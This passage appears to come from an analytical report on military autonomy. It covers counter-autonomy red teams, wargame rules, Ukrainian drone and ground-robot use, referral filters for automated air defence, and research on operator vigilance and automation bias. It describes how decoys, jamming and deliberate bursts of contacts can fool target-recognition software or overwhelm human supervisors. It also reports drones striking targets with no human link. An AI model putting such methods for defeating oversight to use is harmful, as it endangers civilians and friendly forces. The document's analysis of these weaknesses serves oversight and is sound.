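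The 150-drone swarm is probably closer to what the board wanted. One person cannot steer 150 drones, so software must do most of the flying, though it might not choose any targets. The opposing force at Hohenfels also has inflatable decoy vehicles, which count as counter-autonomy when they are used to deceive software that picks targets rather than a soldier watching the drone's video.

Opposing forces may come to use more autonomy. The Army's training centre in Louisiana has chosen Forterra, a maker of autonomous systems, to integrate uncrewed systems for its opposing force and train the soldiers who use them, according to Halldale's *Army Training Center Picks Unmanned Systems Integrator*. Forterra expects the exercises to yield data for decisions about what to buy, which gives it a possible conflict of interest even though it will use equipment from several makers. Simulation can add threats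 that are too numerous to fly. In an Army experiment called PC-C6, a simulation team worked with the opposing force in California to represent threats that would "otherwise be impossible to replicate at scale", according to the U.S. Army's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*.

Progress on red teams has been slower. Four and a half years after the board's second report, DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) reported Bastian's view that there was no well-developed capability to assess AI-enabled systems in the field for such weaknesses. His programme, SABER, aims to build a red team that can serve as a model for others. The team will attack uncrewed ground vehicles over nine months of exercises, then do the same with drones. Proposals were due in May 2025 and the programme lasts 24 months, so it can hardly finish before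 mid-2027.

The Pentagon appears to have moved away from separate leadership for autonomy and counter-autonomy. In September 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, created Project Agincourt to prepare a command for autonomous warfare. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists the duties of the office in charge, which include recommending investments and speeding up testing and fielding, but not countering an enemy's autonomy. The same office supplies defences against drones, as the title of Soldier Systems' *DRPM-UxS Deliver Over 25,000 Autonomous and Counter-Unmanned Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) indicates. A shared office could help the two sides exchange knowledge, which the board also wanted. But it gives nobody of equal rank the job of arguing that the office's own weapons are easy to fool.

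According to Inside Government Contracts, the budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes about $54 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, up from roughly $226 million, and all drone and counter-drone items together come to about $74 billion. Neither total shows how much would go to counter-autonomy in the board's broader sense.

The capabilities of opposing forces in exercises now matter for purchases as well as training. The leaders of Project Agincourt wrote in October 2026 that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. If nobody in the exercises tries to fool target-recognition software, the Pentagon could choose a weapon that simple decoys can fool.

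Political support is less certain than the budget suggests. Homeland Security News Wire's *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?* notes that several leaders who championed drones have left the Army. In January 2026, the Army set up a battalion of about 600 soldiers to absorb Ukraine's lessons, but seven months later it ordered them to return to ordinary infantry tasks. DroneXL points out that the opposing force kept the drone company it had also received that January, and worries that the best lessons might stay with the unit that plays the enemy.

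### How leaving out a countermeasure reverses the lesson

Countermeasures can be added far more cheaply to a game than to an exercise, and omitting one can reverse the game's conclusion. Suppose a sponsor is choosing which of two armed ground vehicles to buy (the numbers here are invented). The remote vehicle has a human operator and hits its target with probability 0.7, but only when its radio link holds. The autonomous vehicle chooses its own targets, hits with probability 0.5 and needs no link.

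| Conditions | Remote vehicle | Autonomous vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| No countermeasures; the link holds 95 per cent of the time | 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 | 0.5 |
| The enemy jams, and the link holds 40 per cent of the time | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.5 |
| The enemy jams and also uses decoys that draw half the autonomous vehicle's shots | 0.28 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

A game without countermeasures favours the remote vehicle. Jamming reverses that result, much as it did for the remotely operated vehicles in RAND's tactical game. Decoys put the remote vehicle ahead again, assuming that a human operator who still has a picture can recognise them. In 20 shots, the remote vehicle would then average 5.6 hits and the autonomous one 5, a difference small enough that chance would often hide it.

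Both countermeasures are plausible. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises US forces to assume poor or no connectivity in most future operations, so 0.95 is a risky default. Trevithick (2026), in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, reports that deception is becoming a primary task for uncrewed platforms in the Army's new concept of operations, and an enemy could use its platforms the same way.

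The lesson changes again if the enemy can afford jammers or decoys but not both. With 100 vehicles firing one shot each, an all-remote force would score 28 hits against jamming, and an all-autonomous force would score 25 against decoys. A force of 40 remote and 60 autonomous vehicles would score about 41 against jamming and 42 against decoys, because neither countermeasure works on the whole force. The sponsor should then buy a mixture, a conclusion that can't be drawn from any of the three rows in the table. If the enemy can afford both after all, the mixture scores only about 26.

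### The rules a game needs

A tabletop game with a 20-sided die could capture all this with five rules:

1. **Secret purchases.** Before play, each side divides a budget between vehicles and countermeasures without showing the other.
2. **Specific effects.** A jammer affects only vehicles that need a link, and a decoy affects only vehicles whose software picks the target.
3. **A link roll.** A remote vehicle can fire if its player rolls 1 to 19, or 1 to 8 under jamming. A card states what the vehicle does when the link fails, such as wait or drive home.
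4. **A hidden target roll.** Behind a screen, the umpire rolls for whether an autonomous vehicle has fired at a tank or a decoy. The player learns only that it fired, until someone checks the result.
5. **Adaptation.** Between turns, a side that has discovered a countermeasure can pay to weaken it or change its vehicles' control mode.

The fourth rule makes the player judge how far to trust the software. After eight shots and no burning tanks, the player has to decide whether the enemy is fooling the software or the results are bad luck. Taking back control exposes the vehicles to jamming, which may be what the enemy wants.

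The fifth rule requires the players to climb the board's ladder. Without it, the side with the better trick on the first turn would probably keep its advantage until the end of the game.

### Invented probabilities and false precision

A figure such as 0.665 looks like a test result, so it gives false precision, just as an invented risk of friendly fire does.

The designer can answer it by testing ranges of values. Without decoys, the remote vehicle is better whenever its link holds more than about 71 per cent of the time (0.5 divided by 0.7). The designer does not need to know whether jamming cuts that figure to 40 or 30 per cent, because the autonomous vehicle is better in both cases. If the autonomous vehicle's hit probability could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, the break-even point lies between 43 and 86 per cent. The remote vehicle is still better at 95 per cent and worse at 40, so the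 choice depends on the estimated hit probability only when the link holds between 43 and 86 per cent of the time.

Decoys are a harder case. With the link at 0.4, the remote vehicle is better only if decoys draw more than 44 per cent of the autonomous vehicle's shots. If experts' estimates of that share range from 20 to 70 per cent, the game cannot establish which vehicle to buy. It still shows that this share matters most, and the sponsor could pay for a trial with real decoys to measure it before buying either vehicle.

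Ranges do not solve every problem, because two games with the same average can play very differently. For example, ten remote vehicles under jamming might average 2.8 hits. If each link fails independently, the chance that no vehicle hits anything is about 4 per cent. If one jammer cuts either all ten links or none, that chance is about 60 per cent. Autonomous vehicles with identical software have a similar weakness, since a decoy that fools one will probably fool the rest. The umpire should therefore roll once for all vehicles that share a link or a program, and try separate rolls in another game to see whether the players would still buy the same force.

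## From approving each action to supervising exceptions

Jamming made the autonomous vehicle worth buying in the invented purchase, and it has a similar effect in Ukraine. Forces there and elsewhere also face more targets than people can check, attacks that arrive faster than people can react, and a shortage of operators. All four problems are reasons to stop having people approve every action, but not all of them lead to supervision.

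### When the link fails

Many Ukrainian attack drones have a function called "target lock". The pilot marks a target on the video, and the drone's software then tracks it and corrects the course. If jamming cuts the video or command link, the drone keeps flying towards the marked target. Links can also fail without jamming. The Hornet, a medium-range attack drone, connects to its pilot through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can break the connection shortly before impact, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relays a Business Insider report.

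With target lock, a human still chooses the target, so the US directive would probably class such a drone as semi-autonomous, like a fire-and-forget missile. A more autonomous drone would choose the target itself. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator guiding a drone to an area, where it searches for and identifies the target on its own. The expert warns that a software error on a long flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

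Neither method puts a human on the loop once the link is lost, because a supervisor needs the link to veto an attack. Jamming is therefore a reason to delegate authority before launch, but it also makes supervision harder.

Jamming does not always force militaries to hand control to the drone. Russia and Ukraine both now fly drones that unspool kilometres of fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and cannot be jammed by radio. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* points out that somebody may cut the cable. Some Ukrainian drones therefore steer themselves over the last stretch.

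In one reported case, Ukrainian drones went much further. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* retells an account that the drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy gave to New Scientist. By his account, about two years earlier, ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut with no link to any human and orders to attack whatever they recognised. Pilots who later inspected the area with other drones found that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. Kokhanovskyy, who works in the defence industry, is the only source for the claim. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator.

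### The hunt for drone crews

Russia has made Ukrainian drone operators scarcer by targeting them. Rubicon, an elite Russian drone organisation, uses radio reconnaissance to locate Ukrainian drone crews and has attacked them systematically since February 2025. The Cipher Brief, an online security publication, reports in an opinion article that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week. RFE/RL's *Inside Rubicon, The Elite Russian Drone Unit Wreaking Havoc On Ukraine's Troops* gives the same figure and attributes it to the military analyst Rob Lee, who said the brigade had reported it. The Cipher Brief's figure probably came from the same claim, so the RFE/RL article is not independent evidence for it.

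The Cipher Brief also reports that another brigade lost most of its vehicles, launch sites, antennas and communications equipment. A CNN report carried by ABC 17 News describes what seem to be the same losses, but in that report a battalion commander in the 93rd Brigade is describing his own unit. A battalion is much smaller than a brigade, so the damage was probably less extensive than The Cipher Brief suggests.

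The general pattern has better support than either number. prm.ua's *The superiority of Ukrainian drones is under threat*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that Rubicon can detect operators up to 10 kilometres from the front, and that Ukrainian soldiers in the Donetsk region admit that losing operators significantly weakens the defence.

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister, wants to take drone operators off the battlefield. According to The Cipher Brief, the near-term goal is to let them fly drones from anywhere in the country, and the final goal is full autonomy. Remote operators would be safer, but each would still fly one drone at a time, so only full autonomy would save much labour. Saving labour matters because many Ukrainian frontline units have only 50 to 60 per cent of the soldiers they should have, The Cipher Brief reports.

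### The robot at the intersection

Ukraine's best-known ground robot protected soldiers in the same way, but a person still operated it. In the summer of 2025, a Droid TW 12.7, a remote-controlled vehicle with a heavy machine gun, reportedly defended an important intersection for 45 days. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) cites a spokesperson for Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, who said the robot and its operator, about 10 kilometres away, stopped every attempted breakthrough without any Ukrainian deaths.

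Several other outlets repeat the story without independently confirming it. ArmyInform's *Our terminator* (2025) relays a video and statement from the same corps. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* relays the unit commander's interview with DevDroid, the robot's manufacturer. The Cipher Brief places the event in late 2025 and describes several robots holding several positions.

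Even if the corps's account is accurate, the robot was not autonomous. Drones overhead watched for enemy movement, and the operator fired the gun at confirmed threats. The robot replaced infantry in a dangerous place, but it still needed fresh ammunition and batteries. Ukrainian officials told Washington Technology that ground robots are much harder to operate than drones because the ground has more obstacles, and that drone pilots cannot simply switch over.

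Robots of this kind are becoming common. Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* cites Fedorov's figure of more than 7,000 ground-robot missions in one month. It also cites a prediction by the commander of the 3rd Army Corps, which also released the video, that units actively using ground robots could need up to 30 per cent fewer frontline infantry by the end of 2026. As the number of robots grows, so does the incentive to let one soldier control several, which requires more autonomy. Kryzhanivska told Washington Technology that Ukrainians oppose letting ground robots decide to kill, because children and elderly people still live where the army fights.

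### 12,000 detections a week

Software that finds targets creates more work for the people who check them. Ukraine's Avengers platform analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief. The platform does not fire weapons, so people validate the targets and decide which ones justify using scarce munitions. The article raises the question of when this validation becomes nominal, with exhausted analysts approving recommendations they cannot meaningfully examine.

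The answer depends on how long a proper check takes. At 30 seconds each, 12,000 checks a week take 100 hours, which three analysts could share. At five minutes each, enough to look at older footage and consider whether civilians are nearby, they take 1,000 hours, or 25 analysts working 40 hours a week. A force with only three analysts for that work would still formally have a human in the loop, but the analysts could not properly check most of what they approved.

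The Cipher Brief presents this as a growing risk in Ukraine and says it has already occurred in other conflicts, including Gaza. It gives no figures for how long Ukrainian analysts spend on a target or how many recommendations they reject, so the argument is plausible but unproven for Avengers. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, makes a stronger claim. He told UNITED24 Media that human-in-the-loop control is an illusion because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine. This claim about human attention and judgment needs experimental evidence.

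Sources also conflict on whether a human must approve interceptions in Ukraine's air defence. The Cipher Brief says that the Octopus, a drone that hunts Russian drones, is designed to work without a human approving each interception. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry's rules ban full autonomy and require a person to verify the target late in the interception. Both reports could be true, since a weapon may be capable of more than its users allow. The Octopus is under in-the-loop control if the crew must press a button to verify the target, but under on-the-loop control if "verify" means only that they watch and can object. UNITED24 Media adds that Ukraine has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons, so the rules may permit either kind of control.

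### Three minutes in Morocco

Software can also speed up a decision that a human still makes. African Lion 2026, a US-led live exercise, ran from April 20 to May 8 in Morocco, Ghana, Senegal and Tunisia. In one drill, staff in the Moroccan city of Agadir used an AI-driven platform from Palantir to help decide on a strike hundreds of miles away. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero said in CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) that the decision took three minutes and might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A human approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to strike it.

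On those figures, the decision was 40 to 60 times faster. But they are one officer's estimate for one decision, and he has a stake in the result because he manages projects for the directorate that brought more than 40 technology vendors to the exercise, according to the U.S. Army. The Army's later account, Birk's *Historic African Lion 26 concludes* (2026), quotes a sergeant major who said the exercise sped up decisions and shortened the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it, but it gives no times. In ADF Magazine's *African Lion 26 showcases high tech future warfare* (2026), a Moroccan officer also says the technology reduced decision-making time. The claim that the process became faster is therefore credible, but the size of the improvement remains uncertain.

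The drill suggests that a process can be made faster without removing the human. If gathering and comparing data used to take two hours, software can save most of that time and leave the approval step unchanged. But the approval then becomes a more noticeable delay. If the officer needed 30 seconds to approve the target, that would be 0.4 per cent of a two-hour process, too little for anyone to gain much by cutting it, but 17 per cent of a three-minute process.

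Whether those 30 seconds matter depends on the target. A parked launcher will usually still be there, but if a missile arrives 13 seconds after the radar detects it, even a three-minute process with no human in it would be too slow. The argument from speed is therefore much stronger for close defence than for planned attacks.

Leonguerrero said that systems that can decide when to fire without a human already exist. General Dagvin Anderson, who leads US Africa Command, called the prospect of AI taking over lethal decisions "ghoulish", but thought it would be foolish not to adopt the technology because adversaries would. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that such battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. In Morocco, a robot vehicle called ULTRA drove itself across the desert, but a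 human still operated its machine gun remotely.

### Guns that already fire by themselves

Automated air defence is much older than the current AI boom. SAGE, which directed US air defences from the late 1950s, combined data from many radars and showed operators which defences could reach a target. The operators then ordered the attack. Later, as CNAS (2021) describes, SAGE could send updates to the weapons without a person in between.

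Later systems could also fire. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that is a warship's last defence against missiles. Aegis connects a warship's radars, computers and weapons, and can defend the ship at longer range. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists both, along with the Army's Patriot missile system, among weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a human firing each shot. By 2015, at least 30 countries had defences with supervised automatic modes.

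Their narrow task made this delegation easier. A missile attacking a ship flies towards it fast and usually low, so engineers can describe it with a few measurements. At sea there are often no civilians near its path. *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting*, from CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, describes the risk of collateral damage as relatively low when a ship defends itself against missiles and torpedoes. The crew can switch the gun off when friendly aircraft are due, and has little time to approve shots anyway.

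Even a weapon with a narrow task can make mistakes. A Phalanx once opened fire on a friendly American jet, according to National Security Journal, a commentary site. Still, the Phalanx's engineers had an easier problem than the designers of a ground robot that must tell a soldier from a farmer in a half-abandoned village. Speed and direction are little help in telling them apart, and the robot may meet hundreds of harmless people for each enemy. A force that wants one person to supervise such a robot needs a way to refer the difficult cases to them.

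### Referral, step by step

Suppose the automatic guns at the air base now belong to a larger network, whose radars and cameras detect 10,000 contacts a day. A contact is anything the sensors report, such as a bird, a delivery drone or an attacker. Referral then works as follows:

1. **Sort.** The software compares each contact's speed, height, route and appearance with known categories, and calculates how confident it is in the match.
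2. **Act.** If the match is good enough and the control mode permits it, the software handles the contact alone. It may ignore a bird, track an airliner or fire at an attacking drone.
3. **Refer.** If the match is poor, or a rule reserves this kind of contact for a human, the software sends it to the operator with its data and the time left for a decision.
4. **Human review.** The operator examines the contact, perhaps calls air traffic control, and tells the guns to fire or hold.
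5. **Default if no answer comes.** When the time runs out, the guns do what the commander has set in advance.

The operator needs the referral early enough to act on it. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, warn about "brittle" automation, which compensates for a growing problem until it suddenly fails. In their example, seaweed fouls the propeller of an uncrewed boat, and the software increases the engine's power to keep the boat on schedule. An operator who sees only that the boat is on time gets no warning before it breaks down. Cowen and Williams want the software to report that it is compensating, and to reduce its own role gradually as conditions get worse.

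Cowen and Williams call approving each action "management by consent" and supervision "management by exception". They prefer consent because it keeps the operator engaged, except when there is almost no time to decide. With 10,000 contacts a day, consent takes a lot of the operator's time.

### One critical contact in 10,000

Suppose one of the day's 10,000 contacts is critical, meaning that a mistake about it would be disastrous. It might be an airliner that has strayed off its route. If an operator needs 30 seconds to review each contact, approving all of them takes about 83 hours of labour a day, which would keep more than ten people busy for eight hours each without a break.

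Now suppose a software filter catches 99 per cent of critical contacts and wrongly refers 1 per cent of the others. On an average day, the operator receives 0.99 critical contacts and 99.99 ordinary ones, about 101 in total, and needs 50 minutes to review them. Only about one referral in 100 is critical. The filter also misses one critical contact every 100 days on average.

Engineers can make the filter more cautious by raising the confidence level below which it refers contacts. The third column below shows the case where the filter then catches 99.9 per cent of critical contacts but also refers 5 per cent of ordinary ones.

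| | Human approves all | Filter | More cautious filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts reviewed per day | 10,000 | 101 | 501 |
| Labour per day | 83 hours | 50 minutes | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| Critical contacts the filter misses | None, as there is no filter | One in 100 days | One in 1,000 days |

Over 1,000 days, the more cautious filter prevents nine misses and adds about 3,300 hours of work, or about 370 hours for each miss prevented. That is worth the extra work if a miss could mean shooting down an airliner, but probably not if it means wasting an interceptor on a balloon. Choosing the setting therefore requires a judgment about how much a mistake matters.

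### The contacts that never reach a human

As with the battery that tracked 1,000 objects, the guns fire at an airliner without a referral to the operator if its data closely match those of an attacking drone. A second operator would not help, because both would see only what the filter sends them.

The 99 per cent catch rate also applies only to contacts like those the engineers used to test the filter. If the enemy finds a flight pattern that makes an important target look ordinary, and the catch rate for critical contacts falls to 50 per cent, the filter will miss one every two days instead of one every 100 days. Nobody would notice the change in the operator's workload, which would fall only from about 101 referrals a day to about 100.

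Random checks are a weak protection against such rare errors. If the operator spent another 50 minutes a day checking 100 contacts picked at random from those the filter had passed as ordinary, a missed critical contact would have about a 1 per cent chance of being among them. With one miss every two days, finding the first would take about 200 days on average. A faster test is to feed the filter recordings of 100 known critical contacts. A filter that works properly should refer about 99 of them, while one with a 50 per cent catch rate would refer about 50. However, the recordings can only include enemy tricks that have already been seen, so the test may not detect a failure caused by a new one.

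Comparing different sensors may help more. If the radar data match a drone but a camera shows an airliner's windows, the software can refer the contact to the human supervisor. The enemy then has to fool both sensors in the same way or wait for fog to block the camera's view.

### Sixty contacts at once

One operator on duty seems enough for an average day, when a referral arrives about every 14 minutes and takes 30 seconds to review. But if the enemy sends 60 drones of a new model, the software refers them all at once because it can't match them to any known model.

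Reviewing 60 contacts takes 30 minutes. If the guns have to act within two minutes, the operator can review four, and the other 56 go to the default. Reviewing all of them in time would take 15 operators. Keeping 15 people on duty day and night costs 360 hours of labour a day, over four times the 83 hours needed on average to approve every contact. (A force that approved every contact would need the same 15 people for this burst.)

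The force has some cheaper remedies. The software could put the most urgent contacts first, which would make better use of the same number of reviews. It could also present 60 drones that look alike and fly together as one group, so that the operator needs only one review and saves nearly half an hour. But if a friendly aircraft has ended up in the group, the operator approves an attack on it along with the rest. Detecting the drones earlier would also help, because at 50 metres a second, each extra 1.5 kilometres of radar range gives the operator time for one more review.

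An enemy who understands the filter can create such a burst deliberately. A few dozen balloons with odd-shaped reflectors might be enough to fill the operator's queue just before an attack. This form of counter-autonomy works by using up the operator's time, even if the software and the operator judge every contact correctly.

### Firing or holding fire

The commander must choose a default before knowing what will be in the queue. Suppose the operator correctly reviews four of the 60 contacts, and these four have the same mix of hostile and friendly objects as the rest.

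| The 60 contacts | If the default is to fire | If the default is to hold fire |
|---|---|---|
| 45 hostile, 15 friendly | The guns fire at 14 friendly objects | 42 hostile drones go unopposed |
| 15 hostile, 45 friendly | The guns fire at 42 friendly objects | 14 hostile drones go unopposed |

Some errors are worse than others, so counting them is not enough. If the friendly objects are cheap drones, firing is clearly better in the first case. If they are aircraft with pilots, the commander may consider losing one as bad as letting ten hostile drones through. Firing at 14 aircraft would then be as bad as letting 140 drones through, while holding fire would let 42 through. With that weighting, and if every shot hits, firing is the better default only when more than 10 out of 11 unreviewed contacts are hostile.

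Phalanx can pass this test easily. Few friendly objects fly toward a warship as fast as a missile, and one missile that gets through can kill much of the crew. The same default would be reckless over an air base where friendly planes take off and land all day, unless the commander also limited it to certain heights and directions.

Holding fire usually does less harm in an attack than in defence. If an attack drone gets no answer from its operator, it can often circle, go home or crash in an empty field, and its side loses a target and perhaps a cheap drone. A drone with target lock instead attacks by default. If the pilot marks a truck and then loses the link, the drone still attacks, even if children have since climbed in. Ukrainian forces accept this because jamming would otherwise waste many of their drones, and because a human chose the target shortly before.

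An enemy who discovers the commander's default can exploit it, whichever it is. If the guns hold fire, the attacker wants the software to refer as many drones as possible. If they fire, the attacker sends decoys to use up ammunition, or flies where friendly aircraft will be in the way. A commander can make this harder by keeping the default secret and varying it. For example, the guns might hold fire on unfamiliar contacts beyond 2 kilometres and fire at those that come closer on a direct course for the base. The crew has to know about every change, though, or it may expect the guns to wait when they are about to shoot.

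### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Moving vehicles need attention for more than firing decisions. Researchers who study human-robot interaction call the number of vehicles one operator can handle "fan-out". It depends on neglect time, which is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to get it working well again.

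*Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

Suppose a ground robot can drive for four minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes one minute. Fan-out is 4 ÷ 1 + 1 = 5. While the first robot drives, the operator spends one minute on each of the other four and returns just as the first needs help again, with no time left for rest or unexpected problems.

In practice, robots do not ask for help in such a neat order. One may have to wait while the operator deals with another, or because the operator has not noticed the request or no longer remembers what that robot was doing. The correction adds this waiting time to the interaction time:

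*Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

If each robot waits one minute on average, fan-out falls to 4 ÷ (1 + 1) + 1 = 3. Waiting time depends on the number of robots, so planners have to measure it in trials with the number they intend to use. Three is also an average, and if all three robots get stuck at once, the last still waits two minutes.

The figure can also change abruptly during a mission. Four minutes may be a fair neglect time for a robot driving along a quiet road. In a firefight, the same robot might need approval for a shot every 20 seconds, with each review taking ten seconds and another ten spent waiting. Fan-out is then 20 ÷ (10 + 10) + 1 = 2. An operator who could supervise three robots on the road must now leave one idle, approve its shots without reviewing them properly, or switch it to automatic fire.

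## What supervision does to attention and judgment

Fan-out is calculated as if an operator were equally alert and careful throughout a shift. Experiments since the 1940s give good reason to doubt this. People miss more as a watch goes on and when the thing they are looking for is rare. They find it hard to take over a task that software has been doing, and they often accept a machine's answer without enough checking. Much of this evidence comes from civilians doing simple laboratory tasks, but official inquiries found related problems among the American Patriot air-defence missile crews that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

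### The first half-hour of a watch

During the Second World War, radar observers in British aircraft watched for the blips of German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had strong reasons to pay attention, but they missed more submarines as the watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test that Mackworth published in 1948. British military personnel watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface, one step per second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and they had to report each skip. Some watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break.

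Detection fell after the first half-hour and stayed low, but a break restored it fully. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with tank crews in mind, puts the initial fall at about 10 per cent, followed by a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. In many later experiments, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15 minutes.

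Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Many of them study it with signal detection theory, which assumes that every look at a screen gives the operator some amount of evidence for a target. Targets give more evidence than clutter on average, but the amount varies, so a weak target can look like clutter. The operator reports a target whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the average evidence from targets and the average from clutter, measured in standard deviations.

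Suppose d′ is 2 and the threshold lies one standard deviation above the average for clutter. If the evidence follows a normal distribution, two different changes can reduce the operator's detections by the same amount:

| Operator's state | Targets reported | Clutter reported as targets |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 16% |
| Threshold rises from 1 to 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Sensitivity falls from 2 to 1 | 50% | 16% |

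In the second row, the operator sees as well as before but demands stronger evidence. In the third, the operator is worse at telling targets from clutter. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of about 75 years of research, reports that in early work Broadbent and Gregory found a higher threshold with no loss of sensitivity, while Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. A third possibility is that people look away or daydream for part of the watch. This reduces both correct reports and false alarms, and is hard to distinguish from the other two explanations.

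The cause matters when designing a supervisor's screen. A brighter symbol could help an operator who has trouble seeing targets, but might do little for one who has stopped expecting them.

### When almost nothing is a target

Mackworth's pointer skipped once in 100 steps, or 36 times an hour. A supervisor of automatic guns may wait days for a contact that needs a human, and people are worse at finding things when they are rare.

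In a 1969 experiment that the 2025 review describes, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to notice when one disc was slightly larger than the others. Between 2 and 36 per cent of the rows contained a larger disc, depending on the condition. When these targets were more common, people found a larger share of them but also raised more false alarms, apparently because they had become readier to say that a target was there.

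Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found a large effect in 2005 with a task closer to baggage screening, in which volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in 100 did.

In the invented air-defence network that referred 101 contacts a day, about one referral in 100 was critical, the same rate as in Wolfe's hardest condition. If the operator also missed 30 per cent of these, about 30 critical contacts would get past the operator in 100 days, compared with one that the filter failed to refer. A better filter would then reduce only the smaller group of misses. The operator's real miss rate could be much lower, because someone with 30 seconds and a telephone line to air traffic control can check more than a volunteer looking at a picture, but referring a critical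 contact does not guarantee that the operator will catch it.

### Taking over from the software

A supervisor who notices a problem still has to understand it. Psychologists divide awareness of a situation into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. At the air base, an operator might perceive a contact at 5 kilometres, understand that it is probably a drone heading for the fuel depot, and project that it will come within a kilometre of the guns in 80 seconds.

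In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested what happens to this awareness when software does the work. Participants made navigation decisions in a simulated driving task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. The help ranged from none to full automation, with intermediate versions in which the participant had to approve the program's choice or could veto it. Then the expert system failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves.

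Participants who had worked with full automation took longer to decide and understood the situation less well than those who had worked by hand. They had seen the basic information but had been less active in working out its meaning. These effects were smaller for participants who had kept some control. The study used a laboratory task and did not test soldiers, so its timings are not a reliable guide to a gun crew's. But the same mechanism could plausibly affect any supervisor, which supports Cowen and Williams's preference for approval when there is enough time.

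Endsley later became chief scientist of the US Air Force. Her office's 2015 report, *Autonomous Horizons*, lists this loss of awareness among the main difficulties of automation. It also warns that decision aids can make people take longer to decide, often without the hoped-for gain in accuracy. An operator with four seconds per drone has little time to read advice.

### Accepting the machine's answer

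Automation bias could affect even an alert operator who has the facts on the screen. In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for this bias by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice described as coming from a human or a machine.

The bias depended on how much people knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly inclined to distrust the machine. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The respondents were members of the public, so the study cannot show how often trained operators make the same mistake. But it suggests that some operators could trust AI more after learning a little about it than if they knew nothing.

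Doubting the machine can be just as harmful. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies in which combinations of people and AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combinations also tended to do worse than the better partner when the AI outperformed the human, and better when it did not.

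Suppose software classifies 100 contacts as friendly or hostile and gets 90 right. If the operator reverses 20 of its answers at random, on average 18 right answers become wrong and two wrong ones become right, so the total falls to 74. Reversals improve accuracy only if more than half of them correct wrong answers. That becomes harder as the software improves, because there are fewer wrong answers.

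Accuracy is not always the right measure for a weapon. If a commander again counts one lost aircraft as equal to ten drones that get through, an operator who stops ten shots and saves one aircraft has done slightly more good than harm, even though nine of the ten reversals were wrong. The review also compared each combination of human and AI with whichever of the two did better alone, which is a demanding test. A combination could do worse than the AI alone and still do much better than the human alone.

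### One minute to identify a Tornado

Patriot was built to defend against aircraft and later gained the ability to shoot down ballistic missiles. Its semi-automatic mode is in-the-loop control, and its automatic mode is on-the-loop control. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Army first told crews not to use the automatic mode, then came to rely on it after using it against Iraqi missiles in 1991. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, saw the system develop over decades of working on it, but he is also defending warnings that he says the Army ignored.

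Late on March 22, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to the Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As the pilot began to descend, a Patriot missile hit the aircraft at about 18,000 feet and killed both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming directly towards them. The system sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they launched a missile in self-defence.

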